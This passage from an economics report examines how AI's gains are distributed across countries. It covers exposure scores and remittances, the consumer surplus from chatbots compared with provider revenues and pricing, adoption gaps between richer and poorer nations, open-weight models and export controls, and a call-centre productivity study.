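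India's score is 0.217, below the Philippines at 0.252 and the United States at 0.323. The score is an average over the whole workforce, and India's IT industry has little effect on it because 35% of Indian workers are in agriculture and only 14% do office and professional work. That 14% earns about 30% of all wages, so AI could affect Indian incomes more than one would expect from the score.

Tajikistan scores 0.222, lower than about four-fifths of the countries. But in 2024 it received $6.8 billion in remittances, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. In 2021, the latest year with a breakdown by country, 79% of its remittances came from Russia, which scores 0.298. When Murugan and colleagues take remittances into account, Tajikistan's score rises to 0.300, above the average. Scores rise in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, most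 remittances come from the United States.

The adjustment probably exaggerates how exposed Tajik families are. The new score is even higher than Russia's, so it appears to be an average for the countries that send the remittances, with no weight for jobs in Tajikistan. GDP doesn't include remittances, which make up about a third of the two combined. Weighting the scores by these shares would give Tajikistan about 0.25, close to the middle of the 141 countries.

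More importantly, 0.298 is the average for all jobs in Russia, including accounting and programming. Many Tajik migrants work on building sites, drive or make deliveries, and current AI can do much less of that work. They could still lose income if Russian office workers lost their jobs and bought fewer new flats, or competed with them for driving jobs. If AI made Russians richer instead, demand for builders could rise, and families in Tajikistan would receive more money.

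## How the value of AI services is split between providers and users

A country that earns nothing from building AI can still gain from using it, as long as AI companies charge less than their services are worth to buyers. Buyers seem to have received nearly all of the benefit from past inventions. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) concluded that American producers kept a tiny fraction of the gains from technological progress between 1948 and 2001. A 2004 version put their share at about 2.2%.

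### How Nordhaus reached 2%

When new technology lowers a company's costs, its customers gain as much of the savings as it passes on in lower prices, and the company keeps the rest. Nordhaus estimated from data on American businesses outside farming that companies keep about 7% of the savings at first. He judged that competition then reduces these extra profits by about 20% a year.

Suppose an invention saves $100 a year. The inventor keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After fifteen years the invention has saved $1,500, and the inventor has kept about $34 of that, or a little over 2%.

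Nordhaus thought investors in the 1990s had forgotten this when they bid up technology shares. He compared them to an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and expects to get rich at today's gold price, even though the price will fall once other people learn to do the same.

The 2% is an average for the whole economy, including many industries where any competent rival can copy a new method, but few companies can afford to train the best AI models. If competition eroded the inventor's profits by only 5% a year, it would keep 5% of the savings over the fifteen years. If it also started with 30% of the savings instead of 7%, it would keep 21%. The estimate is a useful starting point for AI, but the inventor's share could be very different in an industry with three or four strong competitors.

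### What a month without AI is worth

Researchers estimate the consumer surplus from AI chatbots, which most people use for free, by asking how much money people would accept to go without them for a month. In earlier experiments, they paid some participants to stay off Facebook, but the main surveys on AI use hypothetical offers.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each person one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

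Share who accept p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (m/p)^β)

Here m, the amount that half of users would accept, was $11.48, and β measures how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The average amount, which is the area between this curve and 100% for offers up to $500, was $124.50. Paying subscribers who give up AI also save their subscription fee, so the amount they ask for should already be net of that fee.

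Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly consumer surplus.

| Survey | Average value per month | American users | Yearly consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly lower than in March | more than in March | $183 billion |

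The 2024 figures come from an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, whose arithmetic *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) sets out. The latest estimate is from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

In 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States, according to the same article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Users therefore kept about 93% of the combined $104 billion. The $7 billion was revenue before costs.

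The totals depend heavily on a small group of enthusiasts. About 12% of the people surveyed in March 2026 turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The average would be $60 higher if they would have held out for $1,000, and $48 lower if they would have accepted $100 when offered real money. The $11.48 figure is a better guide to the typical user. It is less than the $20 monthly price of a standard subscription, which is consistent with three-quarters of the respondents having no paid plan.

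People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the amount people ask for is the right measure for something they already have, but it probably makes the surplus look larger than the usual definition would.

These estimates cover only the United States. For older digital products such as search engines and social media, researchers have surveyed people in 13 countries. Collis concludes from such work that digital products make welfare less unequal between countries, and the same may be true of AI. But someone who earns $200 a month will accept a smaller payment to give up a chatbot than someone who earns $7,000, even if both rely on it equally, so a worldwide total in dollars would give little weight to users in poor countries.

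### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Providers' revenue has grown much faster than the estimated consumer surplus. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) report the companies' results for July to September 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
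| Growth from the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The adjusted figures leave out pay in company shares, which came to $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With all operating expenses included, Anthropic lost $567 million. Its much larger net losses mostly reflect the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so they are a poor measure of how the business is doing.

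Accounting explains part of the gap in revenue. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's.

OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In the March 2026 survey, 81% of American AI users had used ChatGPT in the past month and 19% had used Anthropic's Claude, or very roughly 94 million and 22 million people.

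More than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, which leaves less than $5 billion a quarter from consumers and advertisers. Spread over 800 million people, that is at most about $2 a month each. It comes to less than $20 billion a year worldwide, compared with a consumer surplus of $183 billion in the United States alone. Consumers therefore still seem to get most of the value of chatbots.

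Gains to businesses are much harder to estimate. A company that pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million gains $2 million, until competition forces it to pass the savings on to its own customers. The surveys don't measure these gains. Businesses now provide most of the revenue at OpenAI and probably at Anthropic too, but we can learn little about business users from the 93% calculated for 2024.

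### Where the revenue goes

AI companies pay much of their revenue to suppliers of computing power. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 58% of its revenue, according to the data firm Sacra. About $5 billion of this went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Some of the money becomes profit for hardware makers, whose margins are far higher than Anthropic's.

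OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

When a provider makes a loss, its investors pay for part of what users receive. Suppose a service is worth $50 a month to a user who pays $20, while the provider spends $25 on computing, $10 of which is economic rent for the suppliers. The user gains $30, the suppliers gain $10 and the provider loses $5, so the total surplus is $35. Between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to market reports cited in 第一财经's *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026).

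Much of this spending pays for training new models and for data centres that will be used for years, so not all of it subsidises current users. A company that earns $2 from each answer that costs $1 to produce can still make a large loss overall because of its research, and it could keep its prices low for as long as investors pay for that research. But at the same price, if each answer costs $3, the company has to cut costs or raise prices. The published accounts don't separate these costs well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

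### Falling prices and the cost of the best model

Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI sells models at several levels of ability, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model produces.

| OpenAI model, 2026 | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June | $1.00 | $6.00 |
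| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, autumn | $10 | $50 |

The price of the cheapest model fell by at least 90% in three months, and its successor is also more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the June and July prices and reproduces an OpenAI chart in which Luna, without the July cut, would have offered worse value than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits the September prices to running its models more efficiently. Competition and efficiency could both explain the cuts, because lower costs make a price cut affordable and a competitor gives the company a reason to make it.

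Customers who want the best model pay more than before. In June, OpenAI's best widely sold model was Sol, at $5 for text sent and $30 for text produced. Astra, its successor at the top of the range, costs twice as much for text sent and two-thirds more for text produced. This pricing resembles Krugman's model of trade, in which a country earns rent on new products until others learn to make them. Similarly, AI companies can charge a premium for abilities nobody else offers yet, but they lose that premium quickly.

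The cost of a finished task is a better measure than the token price, because a model that needs more tokens for the same job may cost more to use even if its token price is lower. 第一财经 reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work and cost about a third as much per task, although the token price fell only by half.

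Anthropic has been under pressure too. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small compared with the $5.4 billion growth in its quarterly revenue over the same period. Customers gained from the cuts, but most were evidently willing to keep paying close to the old prices.

### What $20 a month costs in a poor country

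For many years software companies have charged roughly the same dollar price everywhere, and the standard $20 chatbot subscription followed this pattern. The next table compares the subscription price with approximate national income per person in 2024.

| | Monthly income per person | Share taken by $20 | Price that would take the same share from an average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $7,000 | 0.3% | $20 |
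| Brazil | $830 | 2.4% | $170 |
| India | $220 | 9% | $640 |
| Kenya | $180 | 11% | $780 |

These averages include children and income that never reaches households, so they show only roughly how large the burden is. For the Kenyan workers who labelled data for ChatGPT, $20 was about 14 or 15 hours of take-home pay.

A uniform price also makes AI less useful to businesses where wages are low. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes and AI can do it for 50 cents. An American firm that pays $30 an hour saves $4.50 by using AI, but an Indian firm that pays $3 an hour saves nothing. If the AI's price falls to 17 cents, the Indian firm saves 33 cents and has a reason to start using it, while the American firm's saving rises only to $4.83.

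Providers have started to charge consumers less in some poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.60, when its standard plan cost 1,999 rupees. Go cost about 2% of average income, compared with 10% for the standard plan. A few months later OpenAI made Go free for a year, and Google and the search company Perplexity gave away subscriptions through Indian mobile networks. OpenAI later sold Go in many other countries.

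A low price can be profitable if it attracts enough customers, but each customer adds computing costs, which can cancel the gain. Suppose 2 in every 100 Indian users would pay $20 a month and 12 would pay $4.60. The cheap plan brings in about $55 a month instead of $40. If each subscriber uses $1 of computing, the cheap plan leaves the provider with more, $43 instead of $38. If each uses $3, it leaves less, $19 instead of $34. A chip costs about the same in India as in America, so providers have to give cheaper plans tighter limits or weaker models, or accept a loss to win customers.

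Advertising is another way to pay for free users. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is little more than a dollar a year for each weekly user, and advertisers generally pay less to reach people who have less to spend.

### Whether providers can keep more later

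One argument that users will keep most of the gains is that they can easily switch products. The average respondent in the March 2026 survey used 2.6 AI products. Using several did not significantly change how much people valued AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes. If someone would want $50 to give up every chatbot but only $1 to give up ChatGPT while Gemini is free, OpenAI can't charge them anything close to $50. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. Anyone can also run an open-weight model, which limits what a company can charge for anything but its most advanced work.

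The opposing argument is that today's prices reflect a temporary fight for customers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note on an IMF workshop, warns that the advantages of more computing power and data could produce a "winner-take-most" market. It adds that complicated regulation can favour large firms because small ones struggle to pay for compliance. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, more than thirteen times its current yearly revenue. Few new competitors could raise that much. If some existing providers ran out of money, the survivors could raise prices, especially for businesses that have built their software and routines around one company's models.

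Scarce chips could have the same effect even if no provider leaves the market, because a provider whose servers are already full gains nothing by cutting its prices. But so far the shortage seems to have hurt AI companies more than their customers. Anthropic paid extra for short-term computing while its prices fell, and its adjusted margin dropped from 19% to 15%. Its huge computing commitments could eventually help customers, because a company that has to pay for servers whether or not anyone uses them would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle, just as airlines discount seats that would otherwise be empty.

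Investors appear to expect larger profits. Before Anthropic's planned share listing, press reports put its target valuation at $1.5 to $2 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At 25 times yearly profit, that valuation would require profits of $60 to $80 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion at the third quarter's adjusted rate. If the total value of AI grew tenfold, Anthropic could reach such profits while keeping a smaller share of that value, so they wouldn't have to come at users' expense. But investors may also be repeating the alchemist's mistake and overestimating future profits.

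The best evidence would be the cost of answering customers' requests, published separately from the cost of training. If that cost and prices both halve, users are getting the savings, but if prices hold steady and margins rise for several years, providers are keeping them. Prices for a fixed level of ability would be especially informative after a large competitor closed or chips became plentiful. Surveys could also ask people how much money they would accept to give up one chatbot while keeping the others. An early test may come from India, where the first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go were due to expire in November 2026. If OpenAI can charge those users much more than 399 rupees without losing most of them to a free rival, it has more market power than the price cuts suggest.

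## How fast AI use spreads between rich and poor countries

OpenAI could start selling its cheap subscription across India in a single day, whereas earlier technologies usually took decades to spread from one country to another. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies arrived sooner.

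Such delays can make a country much poorer. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) attributed at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to when each country adopted technologies. Japan, and later the fast-growing economies of East Asia, greatly shortened their delays during the decades when they caught up with richer countries.

### Arrival and intensity of use

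The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Historical records often start too late to show the first use, so Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the technology's growth curve, which tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly. If growth in tractor numbers is still slowing in one country but has settled at a steady rate in another, the first country probably got tractors later.

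Intensity of use is how much of a technology a country uses once it has arrived, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel made in a new kind of furnace. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates both this intensity and the lag before a technology arrives, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down. The estimates allow for the size of each economy, so a low intensity means that a country uses less of a technology than its income would suggest.

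| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Average use relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The delay before new technologies arrive has shrunk fastest in poor countries, so they now reach rich and poor countries at more similar times. But the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown, though not steadily, as with the telephone. Across the 25 technologies studied, use in non-Western countries is about 47% as intensive as in Western ones.

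A new technology can widen the income gap between rich and poor countries even when everyone has access to it, if poor countries use it less. Suppose average income in a rich country is ten times that in a poor one, and a new technology makes each worker who uses it 10% more productive. If 80% of workers use it in the rich country and 10% in the poor one, output rises by 8% and 1% respectively, and the income ratio grows from 10 to 10.7. If the poor country instead got the technology twenty years late but then used it as much as the rich one, the ratio would rise to 10.8 and later fall back to 10. When the increase comes from low use, it may never reverse. Ten such technologies in a row, each used by 80% of workers in the rich country and 10% in the poor one, would raise the ratio to almost 20.

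When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in the spread of technology made the income gap between Western and other countries grow by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Delays in adopting technologies were important in the nineteenth century, while differences in how much countries used them after adoption explain the divergence in the twentieth. The model doesn't explain why some countries used technologies so much less than others.

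Recent digital technologies may be breaking the pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the analysis to mobile networks and renewable energy in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They estimate that 4G networks arrived an average of two years after their invention, and that developing economies use them 35% more intensively than advanced ones. But the 4G data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can connect to it. The paper estimates that developing economies' average use of mobile phones is 43% of the level in advanced economies, and their use of the internet 44%. The evidence that poor countries are catching up is therefore much stronger for access than for use.

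### How many people use AI, and how much

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. AI has reached poorer countries faster than any of these. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. However, these countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so use per person was well below that in rich countries.

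Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) reported that AI tools had gained more than 1.2 billion users in under three years. Since then the company has regularly estimated the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The next table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The "North" is mostly rich countries and the "South" mostly poorer ones.

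| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap in percentage points has grown, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter the number of users grew by about 5% in both. If both kept growing at the same rate, the South would stay proportionally as far behind, while the gap in points would keep widening.

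AI use also varies widely within each group. In the second quarter of 2026, 64.3% of working-age people in Singapore used AI, compared with 33.0% in the United States. The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) gives 13.4% for Thailand and 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, the highest in the world. IT之家 gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which was Microsoft's figure for the first quarter.

Microsoft bases its estimates on data its own products send back, adjusted for differences in operating systems and devices (CoinGeek, 2026). The estimates are probably weaker for countries where most people go online with a phone that runs no Microsoft software. Microsoft also counts someone who tried a chatbot once in three months the same as someone who uses it all day.

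Anthropic's usage index counts conversations with Claude rather than users, so it comes closer to measuring how heavily people use AI. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In August 2025 India had 7.2% of the use but about 27% of the working-age people in the countries covered, so its index was 0.27. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore and 0.2 for Nigeria. The average working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as the average Indian and 23 times as much as the average Nigerian.

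These ratios are far larger than Microsoft's, partly because they compare individual countries at the extremes. Claude is also more popular with programmers than most chatbots are, and coding made up over half of its use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. The index also excludes Nigerians who use only ChatGPT.

The gap has since grown slightly. Anthropic (2026) added up use per person across countries, counting small and large countries equally, and found that the top 20 countries' share rose from 45% in August 2025 to 48% in February 2026. Within the United States, states with low use were catching up over the same period. India was still second to the United States in total use, but its share fell from 7.2% in August 2025 to 5.8% in November, according to a brief by Anthropic.

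Early users may also learn to get more out of AI. Anthropic found that conversations were about four percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had joined at least six months earlier, after accounting for the task, the model and the country. If practice explains the difference, countries that start late are further behind than you would think from counting their users. But people who found Claude useless probably quit within six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled. Claude itself also judged which conversations succeeded.

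### The value of the time saved

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), uses Anthropic's data to estimate the value of the time AI saves. It multiplies the number of conversations about each task by the hours saved per conversation and by the hourly wage for that kind of work.

One example is modifying existing software, which made up about 4.3% of Claude conversations in February 2026. If people have 800 million conversations a week with all chatbots combined, about 34 million would concern this task. Each saves an estimated 3.24 hours, so the total would be 111 million hours a week. At the American wage of $50.89 an hour, that time would be worth $293 billion a year.

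The savings total $2.7 trillion a year across all tasks in 86 countries, using each country's own wages, or 3.4% of the countries' combined GDP. High-income countries account for 96% of the total. Low wages explain part of this, because an hour saved in Kenya is worth fewer dollars than an hour saved in Germany. But the savings are also a much smaller share of GDP in poorer countries. They equal 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income ones and 0.1% in low-income ones.

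The total depends heavily on the 800 million conversations, which nobody has counted. Fan and Nguyen assume 200 million a week for Claude and give it a quarter of the market for professional use. If Claude had 150 million conversations and 35% of the market, the annual saving would be $1.6 trillion. With 250 million conversations and 15% of the market, it would be $6.1 trillion. (This range is for a larger group of countries, for which the main assumptions give $2.9 trillion.)

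Claude also estimated how long each task takes with and without AI, so the total would be too high if Claude generally overstates the time it saves. Anthropic classified only about 46% of the February conversations as work; the rest were personal use or coursework. Fan and Nguyen value the time at professional wages whenever a conversation matches an occupational task, so help with a student's essay can count as a teacher's working time. On the other hand, they leave out businesses that build Claude into their own software, and including these could add over $1 trillion a year. The data come from a single company and exclude China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The total is an estimate of the labour cost of the time saved, not of additional output.

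The division of savings between rich and poor countries is more reliable than the total, because changing the number of conversations changes every country's savings by the same proportion. It still depends on the assumption that users of other chatbots are spread across countries and tasks in the same way as Claude's. If ChatGPT has relatively more users in poor countries, the 96% share for rich countries is too high.

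### Who saves time within each country

Fan and Nguyen's AI concentration index measures whether the time saved by AI goes mainly to well-paid or badly paid occupations. It ranks a country's occupations by wage and compares each one's share of the time saved with its share of employment. In their simplest example, three occupations each employ a third of the workers and get 10%, 20% and 70% of the savings, from lowest paid to highest, which gives an index of 0.4. Equal shares would give 0, and the index approaches 1 when a very small, very well-paid group gets all the savings.

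The United States scores 0.49, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Fan and Nguyen conclude that AI's benefits reach a much broader range of workers in rich countries. That is true in one sense, but the index partly reflects how many professionals a country has. In the United States, professionals make up 23% of workers and get 84% of the time savings. Even if they got all of the savings, the American index would be only about 0.53. In a country where professionals were the best-paid 5% of workers and got all of the savings, the index would be 0.95. Much of the difference between the United States and Tanzania could therefore come from Tanzania's shortage of professional jobs rather than from who uses AI within each job.

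Anthropic's privacy rules may exaggerate the contrast further, because they hide a task in a country's data when too few people there used Claude for it. In a country with few users, common tasks such as coding stay visible while rarer ones are hidden. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow over time, all the visible conversations belonged to a single occupational group.

AI use seems to be spreading to more kinds of work. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. The index could also fall if Claude's customers became more varied while AI use as a whole did not.

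### What slows or speeds adoption

The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills. These obstacles add up. If 70 of 100 adults in a poor country had reliable electricity, 40 of those 70 were online, and 20 of those 40 could read and type well in a language that chatbots handle well, free subscriptions would reach at most 20 of the 100. A voice-call service in the local language could reach many of the other 50 who have electricity, because it requires neither internet access nor literacy. The World Bank recommends low-cost tools of this kind, which it calls "small AI".

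Sub-Saharan Africa faces most of these obstacles at once. About 900 million people there are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. The region has 18% of the world's population but 0.6% of its data centre capacity. For users, the shortage of data centres is probably a less serious problem than being offline, because people with a good connection can use servers in other countries. The shortage matters more for the region's income, since payments for that computing go abroad.

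Internet access is not enough for businesses either. About 23% of formal firms in India say they use AI in some way, compared with 43% in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. The World Bank blames unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy across South Asia. Most Indian workers have informal jobs, so the share of all Indian businesses that use AI is probably much lower.

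Language barriers are easier to remove than a lack of electricity, because a company can improve a model once for everyone who speaks a language, while a power company has to connect each village. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models' better performance in Asian languages. In a single quarter, the share of people using AI rose from 37.1% to 40.6% in South Korea and from 22.5% to 24.7% in Japan. Both countries already had good electricity and internet connections, so the same improvement would probably increase AI use less in a country without them.

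A model can be fluent in a language and still have little information about local laws, forms or school courses. Fan and Nguyen suggest that this is why the concentration index fell faster in countries where English is an official language, since models are trained on many English documents. The effect was very small, at about 0.004 every three months, compared with a gap of 0.49 between the United States and Tanzania.

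Regulation has a stronger statistical link with AI use. Countries that score well on the IMF's measure of regulatory readiness for AI save more time relative to their GDP, even compared with countries of similar income. Clear rules may encourage firms to use AI, for example by setting out what a hospital may do with patients' records. But governments that write good AI rules are likely to govern well in other ways too, so copying the rules alone might achieve little. Internet access did not predict the savings once Fan and Nguyen accounted for income and regulation. It may still matter, because countries with very few Claude users are missing from their data.

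### Skills and the time needed to catch up

Even widespread use of AI may not make a country much more productive. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, find that poor countries have narrowed the gaps in capital and schooling more readily than the gap in productivity. They group economies by productivity and estimate how likely each is to move between groups. The expected time for a country to leave the least productive group is about 65 years if its human capital (the skills and education of its workers) is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above.

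If the chance of leaving the lowest group were the same every year, these times would correspond to about 1.5% a year for a country below the threshold and 4% for a country above it. Over a decade, the chances would be roughly one in seven and one in three. Leaving the lowest group does not make a country rich, and many countries above the threshold still take a long time to leave.

Imam and Temple think skills matter because people need them to apply new knowledge. This fits the experience of Lithuania, whose many engineers may have helped its firms learn from foreign customers. But countries with better-educated workers often also have better governments and infrastructure, so raising schooling just past the threshold might not cut the wait by 40 years.

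AI could make the threshold more or less important. If it mainly helps skilled workers and well-run companies, countries that already have them will pull further ahead. If it makes learning easier, for instance by showing a mechanic how to repair an unfamiliar machine, it could partly replace the skills that poor countries lack. Productivity trials give some evidence on which workers gain most, but the 65- and 25-year figures predate generative AI and can't show which effect will be larger.

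### Open-weight models, distillation and export controls

Access also depends on what suppliers are willing and allowed to provide. The World Bank warns that a few companies in a few economies control the best models, the chips and the data centres, which makes other countries dependent on them. But the dependent countries can adapt existing models without spending billions of dollars to create their own.

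Open-weight models make this easiest, because anyone can download and modify them, and the developer can't later cut off a country that has a copy. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best open-weight model in early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Both delays are much shorter than the 45 years that Comin and Hobijn found for earlier technologies.

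A model that is free to download still needs expensive hardware to run. If a server for a large model costs $400,000 and lasts four years, it costs $100,000 a year before electricity. That is $10 a year for each of 10,000 users, but $1,000 each if only 100 people share it. Many users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, perhaps in another country. Open weights widen access and reduce what the model's developer can charge, but they don't reduce chipmakers' income.

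Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps developers who are behind to catch up. Buying 100,000 worked solutions from experts at $50 per solution would cost $5 million. A strong model could write them for about $2,000, or two cents each, though some would contain mistakes. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

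Sources disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. According to Reuters, one American official said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. For a country that only buys AI, distillation widens access in the short run because it makes cheap alternatives available sooner. It could narrow access later if American companies earned too little to pay for new models, or if they blocked customers in more countries to protect their existing models. Krugman's model of trade has the same tradeoff between cheaper copies now and fewer inventions later.

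The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the details several times. In January 2025 it also announced limits on how many such chips most other countries could buy, but it dropped the plan in May before companies had to comply. These limits would have affected countries building large data centres, such as Malaysia, more than countries whose people use AI on servers abroad. The controls on China affect poorer countries indirectly. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can train fewer open-weight models and serve fewer foreign customers, which reduces access to AI. But the shortage also gives them more reason to design models that need less computing power, which are cheaper for everyone to run.

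China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but still let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. A clinic in Kenya that has downloaded a Chinese model could therefore keep using it, but the next version might arrive later or not at all.

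## What AI has done to productivity in rich and poor countries

The number of AI users in a country doesn't show whether they produce more. The best-known measurement of AI's effect on productivity comes from a company that served customers in the United States with support staff mostly in the Philippines.

### A call centre for American customers

The company sells software to small businesses and answers their technical questions in text chats. It gave some of its support agents an AI assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

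*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) uses data on 5,172 agents and 3 million chats. Only two people could train agents to use the assistant, so the company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let the researchers compare agents who already had the assistant with similar agents who didn't yet.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-service agents whose managers chose who got an AI assistant first. The World Bank lists the study as a randomised trial, but only a pilot of about 50 workers was randomised. The chosen agents were already solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had the assistant, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimate that the assistant added 0.3 solved problems an hour, or 15%. Agents finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, and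 customers were as satisfied as before.

The least skilled agents solved about 30% more problems. Agents who used the assistant did as well after two months in the job as unassisted agents did after more than six. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The supplier had given extra weight to top agents' chats when it trained the system, so novices were probably learning methods that the best agents already used. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

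About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, some for the software company and others for contractors. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell how much of the 15% gain the agents received. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. If bonuses rose in proportion to output, pay would rise by 3 to 6%, but it might not rise at all if managers also raised the targets.

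The agents did gain in other ways. Customers treated them more politely, and fewer new agents quit. Their written English improved, and they still worked faster during system outages than they had before the system was introduced. These skills could help them in their next job.

The American company probably received much of the rest, at least where it paid contractors by the hour. The gain then appears in American productivity figures, although the workers who became more productive live in the Philippines.

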